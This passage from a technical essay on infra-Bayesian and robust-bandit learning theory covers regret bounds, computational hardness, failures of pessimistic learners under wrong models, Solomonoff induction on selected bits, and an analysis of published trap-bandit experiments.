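Appel and Kosoy also treat games with states, played in T episodes of H steps with n states and A actions. Each action in each state has a credal set over rewards and next states. Tian and colleagues previously achieved maximin regret of order H²(nA)^(1/3) T^(2/3). Appel and Kosoy obtain order H√(n³AT), under an assumption that roughly limits the total reward per episode to 1, which explains why their bound has one less factor of H. If we put both bounds on the same reward scale and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only after about n⁷A episodes. With five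 states and four actions, that is about 312,500 episodes. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve a √T rate.

The proof for games with states uses inequalities, despite the difficulty with inequalities on a sphere. It replaces each law with a simpler one that recommends one action per state and sets a lower limit on a weighted combination of that action's reward and next state. This works because there are finitely many states and actions. The bound grows with their number.

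### The coefficient for hindsight regret

A similar coefficient describes how hard it is to achieve low hindsight regret. In *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making* (2022), Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues studied opponents that pick a new model from a known class in every round, where a model gives each decision a distribution over rewards and observations. They proved that the best achievable regret depends on the coefficient of a larger class that also contains all mixtures of the models. The mixtures matter because an opponent that picks a model at random in each round produces data from a mixture.

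For finitely many arms, and for linear or convex rewards, the class already contains mixtures of its models, so letting the opponent change models does not raise the coefficient. This is why these problems remain learnable in the adversarial setting. In games with states, mixing can create new behaviour, as the random relabelling did in the combination-lock game, and the coefficient can then be exponentially larger than for a fixed model. In a robust bandit, the same law holds throughout and nature can vary its behaviour only within that law's credal sets, so the class of laws doesn't have to include mixtures of different laws.

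Foster and colleagues' algorithm is closer to EXP3 than the robust-bandit algorithms are. It applies exponential weights to estimated rewards, then solves an optimization problem like Lattimore and György's to choose the estimates and the probability of drawing each decision. Its running time is proportional to the number of decisions.

### A polynomial-time learner

Neither Kosoy's theorem nor Appel and Kosoy's theory shows that a computer can run the learner in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for a class of robust bandits with infinitely many arms. In their setting, the arms x and the outcomes y each form a ball, the reward is linear, and a law consists of equations of the form

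Cy + Bx + d = 0

for the expected outcome y. The vectors (1, x, y) that satisfy these equations lie in a linear subspace, so learning the law amounts to learning that subspace.

Their first algorithm represents what it has learned by an ellipsoid, which starts small and grows as evidence arrives. IUCB starts with all laws and removes some, whereas this learner starts with few plausible outcomes and adds more. The approach is still optimistic, because the worst case over a small set of outcomes is better than over a large one. The learner plays in blocks of n rounds:

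1. If some arm has no plausible outcome, play it. Otherwise, play the arm with the best worst-case reward over its plausible outcomes.
2. At the end of the block, average the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it.

Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about ln n of them. A block that leads to an enlargement may have regret of order n. In any other block, the average outcome was already plausible, so the reward falls short of V by at most about 1/√n per round. The total regret is therefore of order n + T/√n, up to logarithms. Setting n = T^(2/3) makes this of order T^(2/3), again up to logarithms. For a million rounds, each block lasts 10,000.

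Fixed blocks waste time, because an average far outside the ellipsoid would be conspicuous much earlier. The second algorithm considers every outcome, but adds a penalty to the implausible ones. It scores each arm by

U(x) = min over y of (r(x, y) + λp(x, y)),

where r is the reward, λ > 0, and p is the squared distance from the centre of the ellipsoid, scaled to equal 1 on its surface. This is another way to combine pessimism with an offset, like the earlier formula with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

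With high probability, an outcome's reward falls short of the arm's guaranteed value by at most c√p, where c grows only logarithmically with T. Since c√p is at most λp + c²/(4λ), the score of every arm is at least its guaranteed value minus c²/(4λ). The learner plays the arm with the highest score, so for any outcome y,

V − r(x, y) ≤ λp(x, y) + c²/(4λ).

The learner can compute the first term on the right as it goes, and it ends the block once the block's length times the value of p for the average outcome reaches 1. The first term then adds regret of order λ per block, and the second adds about 1/λ per round. There are about ln T blocks, so setting λ to √T gives regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. No learner can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, because the setting includes ordinary linear bandits. Kosoy and Pathak had proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly on their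 own, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved it to √T, working from their notes.

The learner still has to find the arm with the highest score, where each arm's score is a minimum over outcomes. Convex duality turns this minimum into a maximum over additional variables, leaving a single maximization problem. That problem is not convex, but it has only six constraints, all at most quadratic. An algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves such problems to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

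### Where computation becomes hard

Small changes to this setting make the problem NP-hard, so a polynomial-time learner would yield fast algorithms for many problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

| Setting | Polynomial-time learner |
|---|---|
| Arms and outcomes form balls | Yes, with regret of order √T |
| Arms form a simplex, outcomes a ball | Yes, by running EXP3 on the corners |
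| Outcomes form a simplex, arms a ball | NP-hard |
| Arms form a cube or a general polytope, outcomes a ball | NP-hard |
| Both form balls, but the coefficients C may depend on the arm | NP-hard |

The third row matters most in practice, because the probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes, such as the patient's eight possible combinations of symptoms, form a simplex. The result does not rule out fast learners for particular problems, or for small ones like the traffic lights, where the city chooses only four durations.

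In the last three rows, finding the best arm is hard even when the law is known. For the cube, Kosoy and Pathak show this using the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. Each corner of the cube represents one division, and a corner's guaranteed reward rises with the number of links between the groups, so finding the best arm solves the network problem. With 50 nodes, the cube has 2⁵⁰ corners, about a quadrillion.

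Learning can be hard even when finding the best arm for a known law is easy. In another construction, each law has its own group of k nodes, and every pair in that group is linked. The learner's arm is its guess at the group, and its reward is the share of pairs in the guessed group that are linked. A learner that knows the law can name the group immediately. But here the learner sees only the network, which is the same in every round. To keep its regret low, it has to find k nodes that are all linked to one another, which is the NP-hard clique problem. The first round gives the learner all the information it will ever get, so the difficulty is entirely computational.

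## Does pessimism within hypotheses help when the model is wrong?

The regret bounds for robust bandits require the true law to be in the learner's class. This is weaker than realizability because a law can leave most of the world unspecified. The law of total ignorance is true in every world, but it guarantees almost nothing, so low regret relative to it means little. Pessimism therefore helps a learner with a wrong model only if some true law in its class also specifies enough about the world. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses a series of small examples to examine how much is enough.

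### How low regret can hide bad behaviour

Suppose arm X always has loss 0 and arm Y always has loss 1, so the learner should always play X. After each choice, the learner also sees a bit that its choice does not affect. Suppose all its hypotheses treat the bits as independent draws, and its policy is to play Y as long as the bits alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, then switch permanently to X at the first deviation.

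This policy plays Y twice on average if the bits are fair coin tosses, and at most 2.2 times on average if the coin is biased. It therefore has low regret under every hypothesis, but if the bits alternate, it has a loss of 1 in every round. A little noise in the pattern doesn't necessarily prevent these losses, because a looser version of the policy can tolerate occasional deviations and still have low regret on independent draws.

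A larger class leaves the same problem on other sequences. Suppose the learner adds hypotheses with a finite number of hidden states, including some that generate alternating bits. The problem remains for a sequence with a 1 in every round whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1) and a 0 in the rest. All the finite-state hypotheses make a long stretch of this sequence extremely unlikely, so a low-regret learner may still play Y throughout that stretch.

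The essay's author concedes that such policies look contrived and that ordinary training might never produce one, but the regret bound does not exclude them. By contrast, a Bayes-optimal learner never plays Y if it is certain that its choices don't affect the bits and at least one of its hypotheses gives every finite sequence a positive probability. Under those conditions, replacing Y with X lowers its expected loss after any history. This argument fails once the learner suspects that its choices might affect the bits.

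### How much a partial law has to explain

Now suppose that each 1 adds 10 to the learner's loss, on top of the loss from Y. Suppose also that each hypothesis is a law that confines the probability of a 1 to an interval, which is the same for both arms. The odd policy still has a maximin regret of at most about 2.2 under every such law.

Under total ignorance, an adversary could make the learner lose 10 per round by always producing a 1. If it kept the bits alternating instead, the learner would lose 1 in every round for playing Y and another 10 in every second round, an average of only 6 per round. Because the worst case doesn't involve the alternating pattern, the flaw hardly affects the policy's guaranteed value.

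If the bits do alternate, the learner loses 6 per round when it could have lost 5. Its maximin regret is far below zero, because a loss of 10 was possible under the law. Its hindsight regret does reflect the mistake. Since the loss from Y is 1 higher than the loss from X in every round, EXP3's regret bound implies that EXP3 would play Y at most about 1,830 times in 10,000 rounds.

Sharper laws can rule out such mistakes without describing the whole sequence. Suppose a law requires a 0 in every round whose number is divisible by 4 or 9 and leaves the others open. Under this law, a learner that always plays X has a worst-case loss of 6.67 per round. About 60.8% of whole numbers are square-free, so a learner that plays Y throughout the square-free sequence loses 6.08 + 1 = 7.08 per round. The adversary would now choose that sequence, and the learner's regret under this law would grow by about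 0.41 per round. A learner with low maximin regret therefore can't make this mistake.

A weaker law would not have been enough:

| Rounds in which the law requires a 0 | Worst-case loss per round if the learner always plays X | Loss per round from playing Y on the square-free sequence | Does low regret exclude the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 7.08 | No |
| Multiples of 4 | 7.5 | 7.08 | No |
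| Multiples of 4 or 9 | 6.67 | 7.08 | Yes |

In these examples, a law protects the learner from a mistake only if the good luck the law leaves unexplained is worth less than the loss from the mistake. The law about multiples of 4 leaves 1.42 per round unexplained, and playing Y loses only 1, so this law is too weak. If playing Y lost 0.5, even the law about multiples of 4 or 9 would be too weak, and the learner would need one that also covered multiples of 25.

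The hope for infra-Bayesianism is that a fairly small class of laws could come close enough to every environment the learner is likely to meet. The essay calls this direction promising, but its author doubts that anyone can make "likely to meet" precise enough to prove much.

### Unexplained good fortune

The same condition causes a stranger failure when things go well. Suppose a learner knows that a hot stove always burns its hand. It is raining and the learner has stubbed its toe, as it expects from an adversary. When the rain stops, it suspects a trick to lure it to the stove and keeps away. Then it finds a coin in its pocket. The sunshine and the coin together are worth more to it than an unburned hand, so no adversary would have allowed both just to cause a burn. None of the learner's laws explains this luck, so its regret bound no longer rules out touching the stove.

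A commenter on the essay argued that a learner who touches the stove is exploring, and that early chemists may have looked just as foolish to their neighbours. An optimistic algorithm of the kind used for robust bandits would touch the stove only if some plausible law made it worthwhile. The author replied that this learner had already burned its hand many times, and that it is odd for a guarantee about stoves to fail because of the weather.

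The commenter also considered a stricter standard than low regret, which would require the learner to approach a policy that remains optimal when the environment contains a little noise. Suppose a bad observation adds a loss of 1, a good one adds none, playing arm a adds none, and playing arm b adds 0.1. Under total ignorance, always playing a is optimal. Playing b only after good observations is also optimal, because in the worst case there are none. With noise, a few good observations occur, so the second policy plays b and incurs unnecessary loss. But a more precise law might also be true, under which playing b brings about good observations. There need not be a single policy that is optimal under both laws, so the commenter gave up the requirement in that form. The commenter tentatively concluded that a learner with a rich enough prior never finishes learning that the stove always burns,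 and may have to keep testing it.

Another proposed repair is to add laws that limit how much harm the adversary can do. For example, one law might be that the stove always burns and everything else causes the learner an average loss of at most some amount per round. With a range of such laws, the learner could explain a pleasant day by concluding that the adversary is only moderately hostile.

The author rejects this because the law has to specify an averaging period. If the period is fixed, as in "at least 50 good observations in every 100 rounds", a long enough run of bad luck falsifies the law. If good and bad runs keep getting longer, they eventually falsify every law of this kind, even though the world remains far better than the worst case.

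The alternative is to average over the learner's whole life, but then the law has to refer to how long the learner lives. This would also allow laws that are too harmful for any learner to test. For example, the stove might burn the learner until half its life is over and then turn things to gold. Testing this would take half a lifetime of burns, but a learner that ignored it could miss a fortune. If the gold came after a fixed 1,000 burns, those burns would become a negligible part of the learner's life as it grew longer.

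### False promises

A learner can also fail because its prior makes it trust the wrong hypothesis. With the same costs as before, the bits might spell out a message in Morse code promising 1,000 rounds of 0s if the learner plays Y until round 1,000. The learner does so, but the 0s don't come. A new message then contains an apology and the same offer for round 10,000.

A Bayesian learner falls for this repeatedly if its prior favours hypotheses in which a message appears and the promise is kept, and gives very little weight to other explanations of the messages. Suppose it assigns each new promise a 50% chance of being true. In round t it accepts a loss of 1 for an even chance of avoiding a loss of 10 at around round 10t. If it discounts the future with an effective horizon of 10,000 rounds, it keeps accepting until about round 1,800. None of its hypotheses involves permanent damage and its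 class is learnable, but it fails because the environment that sends false promises is outside the class.

Pessimism doesn't prevent this. Suppose an infra-Bayesian learner gives high weight to laws that force the adversary to send the messages and keep the promises, and little or none to laws that force it only to send them. If the law didn't force the messages, an adversary with enough control over the bits to write Morse code would have produced 1s instead. The learner therefore concludes that the adversary was forced to send the messages, and it trusts the promise. The author suspects that a prior favouring simple hypotheses might fix both learners, in which case pessimism would contribute little to the fix.

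### Solomonoff induction on selected bits

Solomonoff induction, which dates from around 1960, uses such a prior. It is a Bayesian forecaster whose hypotheses are all the computer programs that output bits, with more weight on shorter programs. If a program of k bits generates the whole sequence, the forecaster's total error, measured by adding up the probability it gave to the wrong bit in each round, is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, according to *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026).

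That guarantee doesn't cover a sequence in which every even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that Solomonoff induction still learns the pattern. More generally, if a computable rule predicts some of the bits, abstains on the others and is right whenever it predicts, then the probability Solomonoff induction assigns to the correct bit approaches 1 in the rounds where the rule predicts.

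The forecaster must first rescale its probabilities, because some programs stop producing output and the raw probabilities of 0 and 1 therefore add up to less than 1. Lattimore and colleagues constructed a sequence of repeated bits on which the raw probability of the correct bit does not approach 1.

Their proof considers the programs whose output breaks the rule. Because the rule is computable, we can cut off each program's output at its first violation, which turns it into a program for one particular finite string. As a sequence gets longer, the programs that print exactly the string so far and then stop make up a vanishing share of the total weight of programs whose output begins with that string. The violating programs therefore lose their influence.

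The last step relied on an unpublished result, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version. They proved in another way that the squared errors on the predicted bits have a finite sum, which also implies that the errors approach zero. Their bound on this sum grows exponentially with the length of the rule's program, with ten extra bits multiplying it by roughly a million. For some rules, the sum of the unsquared errors grows without limit, though very slowly.

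They obtained a much smaller bound for classification, where the learner sees an item and predicts its label. If the rule that assigns the labels runs within a fixed time limit, the bound grows only as a power of the length of the rule's program, however complicated the items are. In their example, a simple rule can tell black-and-white films from colour ones, even though nobody could write down a realistic distribution over films.

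Noisy patterns are harder. *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction* describes a simple case in which a fair coin determines the odd bits and an adversary who has seen all earlier bits chooses the even ones, possibly in an uncomputable way. Nobody has proved that the forecaster's probabilities for the odd bits approach 1/2.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, settled the noisy case for a version of the forecaster whose programs can consult a reflective oracle. A reflective oracle is an idealized device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that use the same oracle. Unlike the ordinary forecaster, this version can be a component of its own hypotheses.

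Suppose a computable rule confines the probability of a 1 in each round to an interval, which can be the full range from 0 to 1 when the rule makes no prediction. Kusum constructs a hypothesis that copies the forecaster but moves any forecast outside the interval to the nearest endpoint. The forecaster's class contains this hypothesis, so the forecaster's total logarithmic loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most an amount proportional to the length of the rule's description. If the true probability lies in the interval, moving a forecast by a distance d lowers its expected loss by at least 2d². The expected sum of the squared distances is therefore finite. Each extra bit in the rule's description adds at most about 0.35 to the bound on this sum, or 35 to the bound on the expected number of forecasts that miss the interval by more than 0.1.

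These interval rules are laws for a learner that only observes, so a Bayesian with rich enough hypotheses can learn a partial law without pessimism. But no real computer can run either forecaster, whereas an infra-Bayesian learner can directly use Kosoy's hypothesis that every second bit is 0.

Accurate forecasts on selected bits also don't determine how to act. The false-promise example leaves open whether a reward-maximizing learner with a Solomonoff-style prior would always play X, because distant promised rewards could outweigh what it has learned.

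### Experiments with pessimistic learners

The bandit experiments that Aryal and colleagues published in May 2026 fall short of testing what happens when a hypothesis is missing. In the earlier interval bandit (0.3 to 0.7 for arm 1, 0.4 to 0.8 for arm 2), they compared the infra-Bayesian learner with Bayesian learners that were certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. The Bayesian learners that expected arm 1 to be better had a worse worst case, but one with a uniform prior would have chosen arm 2, as the infra-Bayesian learner did.

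Minimax regret also favours arm 2, since the largest possible regret per round is 0.3 for arm 2 and 0.5 for arm 1. The experiment therefore shows that an arbitrary prior can be harmful, but it cannot show that pessimism is better than a neutral prior. If the intervals had been 0.3 to 0.9 for arm 1 and 0.4 to 0.6 for arm 2, the uniform prior and minimax regret would have favoured arm 1, while the infra-Bayesian learner would still have played arm 2.

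The trap bandit, the earlier experiment with safe and risky worlds, is more informative. The two arms pay 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The reported regrets imply that in a risky world the better-paying arm has a 1% chance of giving −1,000, and that each run lasts 100 rounds. Besides the greedy Bayesian, which always plays the arm with the highest expected reward, Aryal and colleagues tested a Bayesian that uses Thompson sampling.

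| Share of risky worlds | Learner | Prior for a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

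The Bayesian with the wrong prior learns from its first catastrophe, but each pull has only a 1% chance of causing one. The first catastrophe typically happens after more than 60 rounds, and in about a third of runs it never happens. Thompson sampling performs barely better.

When most worlds are safe, median regret does not reflect the occasional disaster. The greedy Bayesian's average regret, including the 1% of worlds that are risky, would be roughly 7, still far below the infra-Bayesian learner's 39.6.

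The gap of 600 in risky worlds depends on which wrong prior the Bayesian has. Pulling the trapped arm in a risky world loses 9.6 on average, while avoiding the better arm in a safe world loses only 0.4. A greedy Bayesian that knows which arm gives more reward will therefore avoid that arm if it puts the chance of a risky world above 4%. A Bayesian that thought safe and risky worlds equally likely would behave much like the infra-Bayesian learner in both. Aryal and colleagues did not include such a Bayesian.

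Both learners also had the true world among their hypotheses and knew how large the catastrophe would be. The Bayesian learner failed because its prior gave the true world too little weight. These experiments therefore support using pessimism to protect against a badly wrong prior, although pessimism considerably reduces performance when the prior is right. They did not test the case where the true world is missing from the hypotheses.

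### Irreversible actions

Despite its name, the trap bandit has no irreversible actions. A loss of 1,000 is large, but the learner has the same choices in the next round. In the earlier example, the first move leads permanently to Heaven or Hell, so the learner can't use what it discovers to change the outcome.

None of the regret standards solves this problem. As in the earlier game where the first choice fixed all later losses, hindsight regret does not count the damage, and no learner can keep policy regret low in both versions of the world. Maximin regret fails in the same way as policy regret, because each version is a law. Guarantees for games with states therefore need an assumption that rules out traps. According to the performance-guarantees essay, Kosoy's result for laws with finitely many hidden states requires that the learner can get from any state to any other, whatever the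 adversary does.

A prior still produces a decision, though without a guarantee. If the learner assigns weight 0.6 to the law under which left leads to Heaven and 0.4 to the opposite law, it goes left. If a single law allows both possibilities, the two moves have the same worst case, so pessimism gives no reason to prefer either.

The usual argument is that a pessimist isn't paralysed by disasters it can't exclude, such as a meteor that could kill it at any moment, because a law under which every choice ends equally badly doesn't affect its decision. The earlier law that guaranteed a reward of 0 had no effect for the same reason. A learner that gives 95% of its weight to an ordinary bandit and 5% to "anything might happen, including a meteor" plays as if the bandit were certain.

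The law still affects how the learner compares its choices if some are better than others even when the meteor is coming. Suppose saying goodbye to one's family gains 0.1 if the meteor is coming and loses 0.02 if it isn't. With the same weights, the expected gain is 0.005 and the expected loss is 0.019, so the learner keeps playing. If the learner instead had a single law that allowed for the meteor, it would assume the worst and say goodbye.

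This reply deals with disasters the learner cannot avoid, whereas a trap depends on the learner's choice. Suppose a law with a weight of 1% makes one untried arm fatal, and the learner could otherwise expect to earn about a million over the rest of its life. That law lowers the arm's score by about 10,000, so the learner will try the arm only if it expects a larger gain from the other laws. A Bayesian who gave the same weight to the arm being certainly fatal would make the same calculation. If the law merely allows the arm to be fatal, the infra-Bayesian learner still counts the whole 10,000, while a Bayesian would multiply it by the probability of death. Neither can check its figure without pulling the arm.
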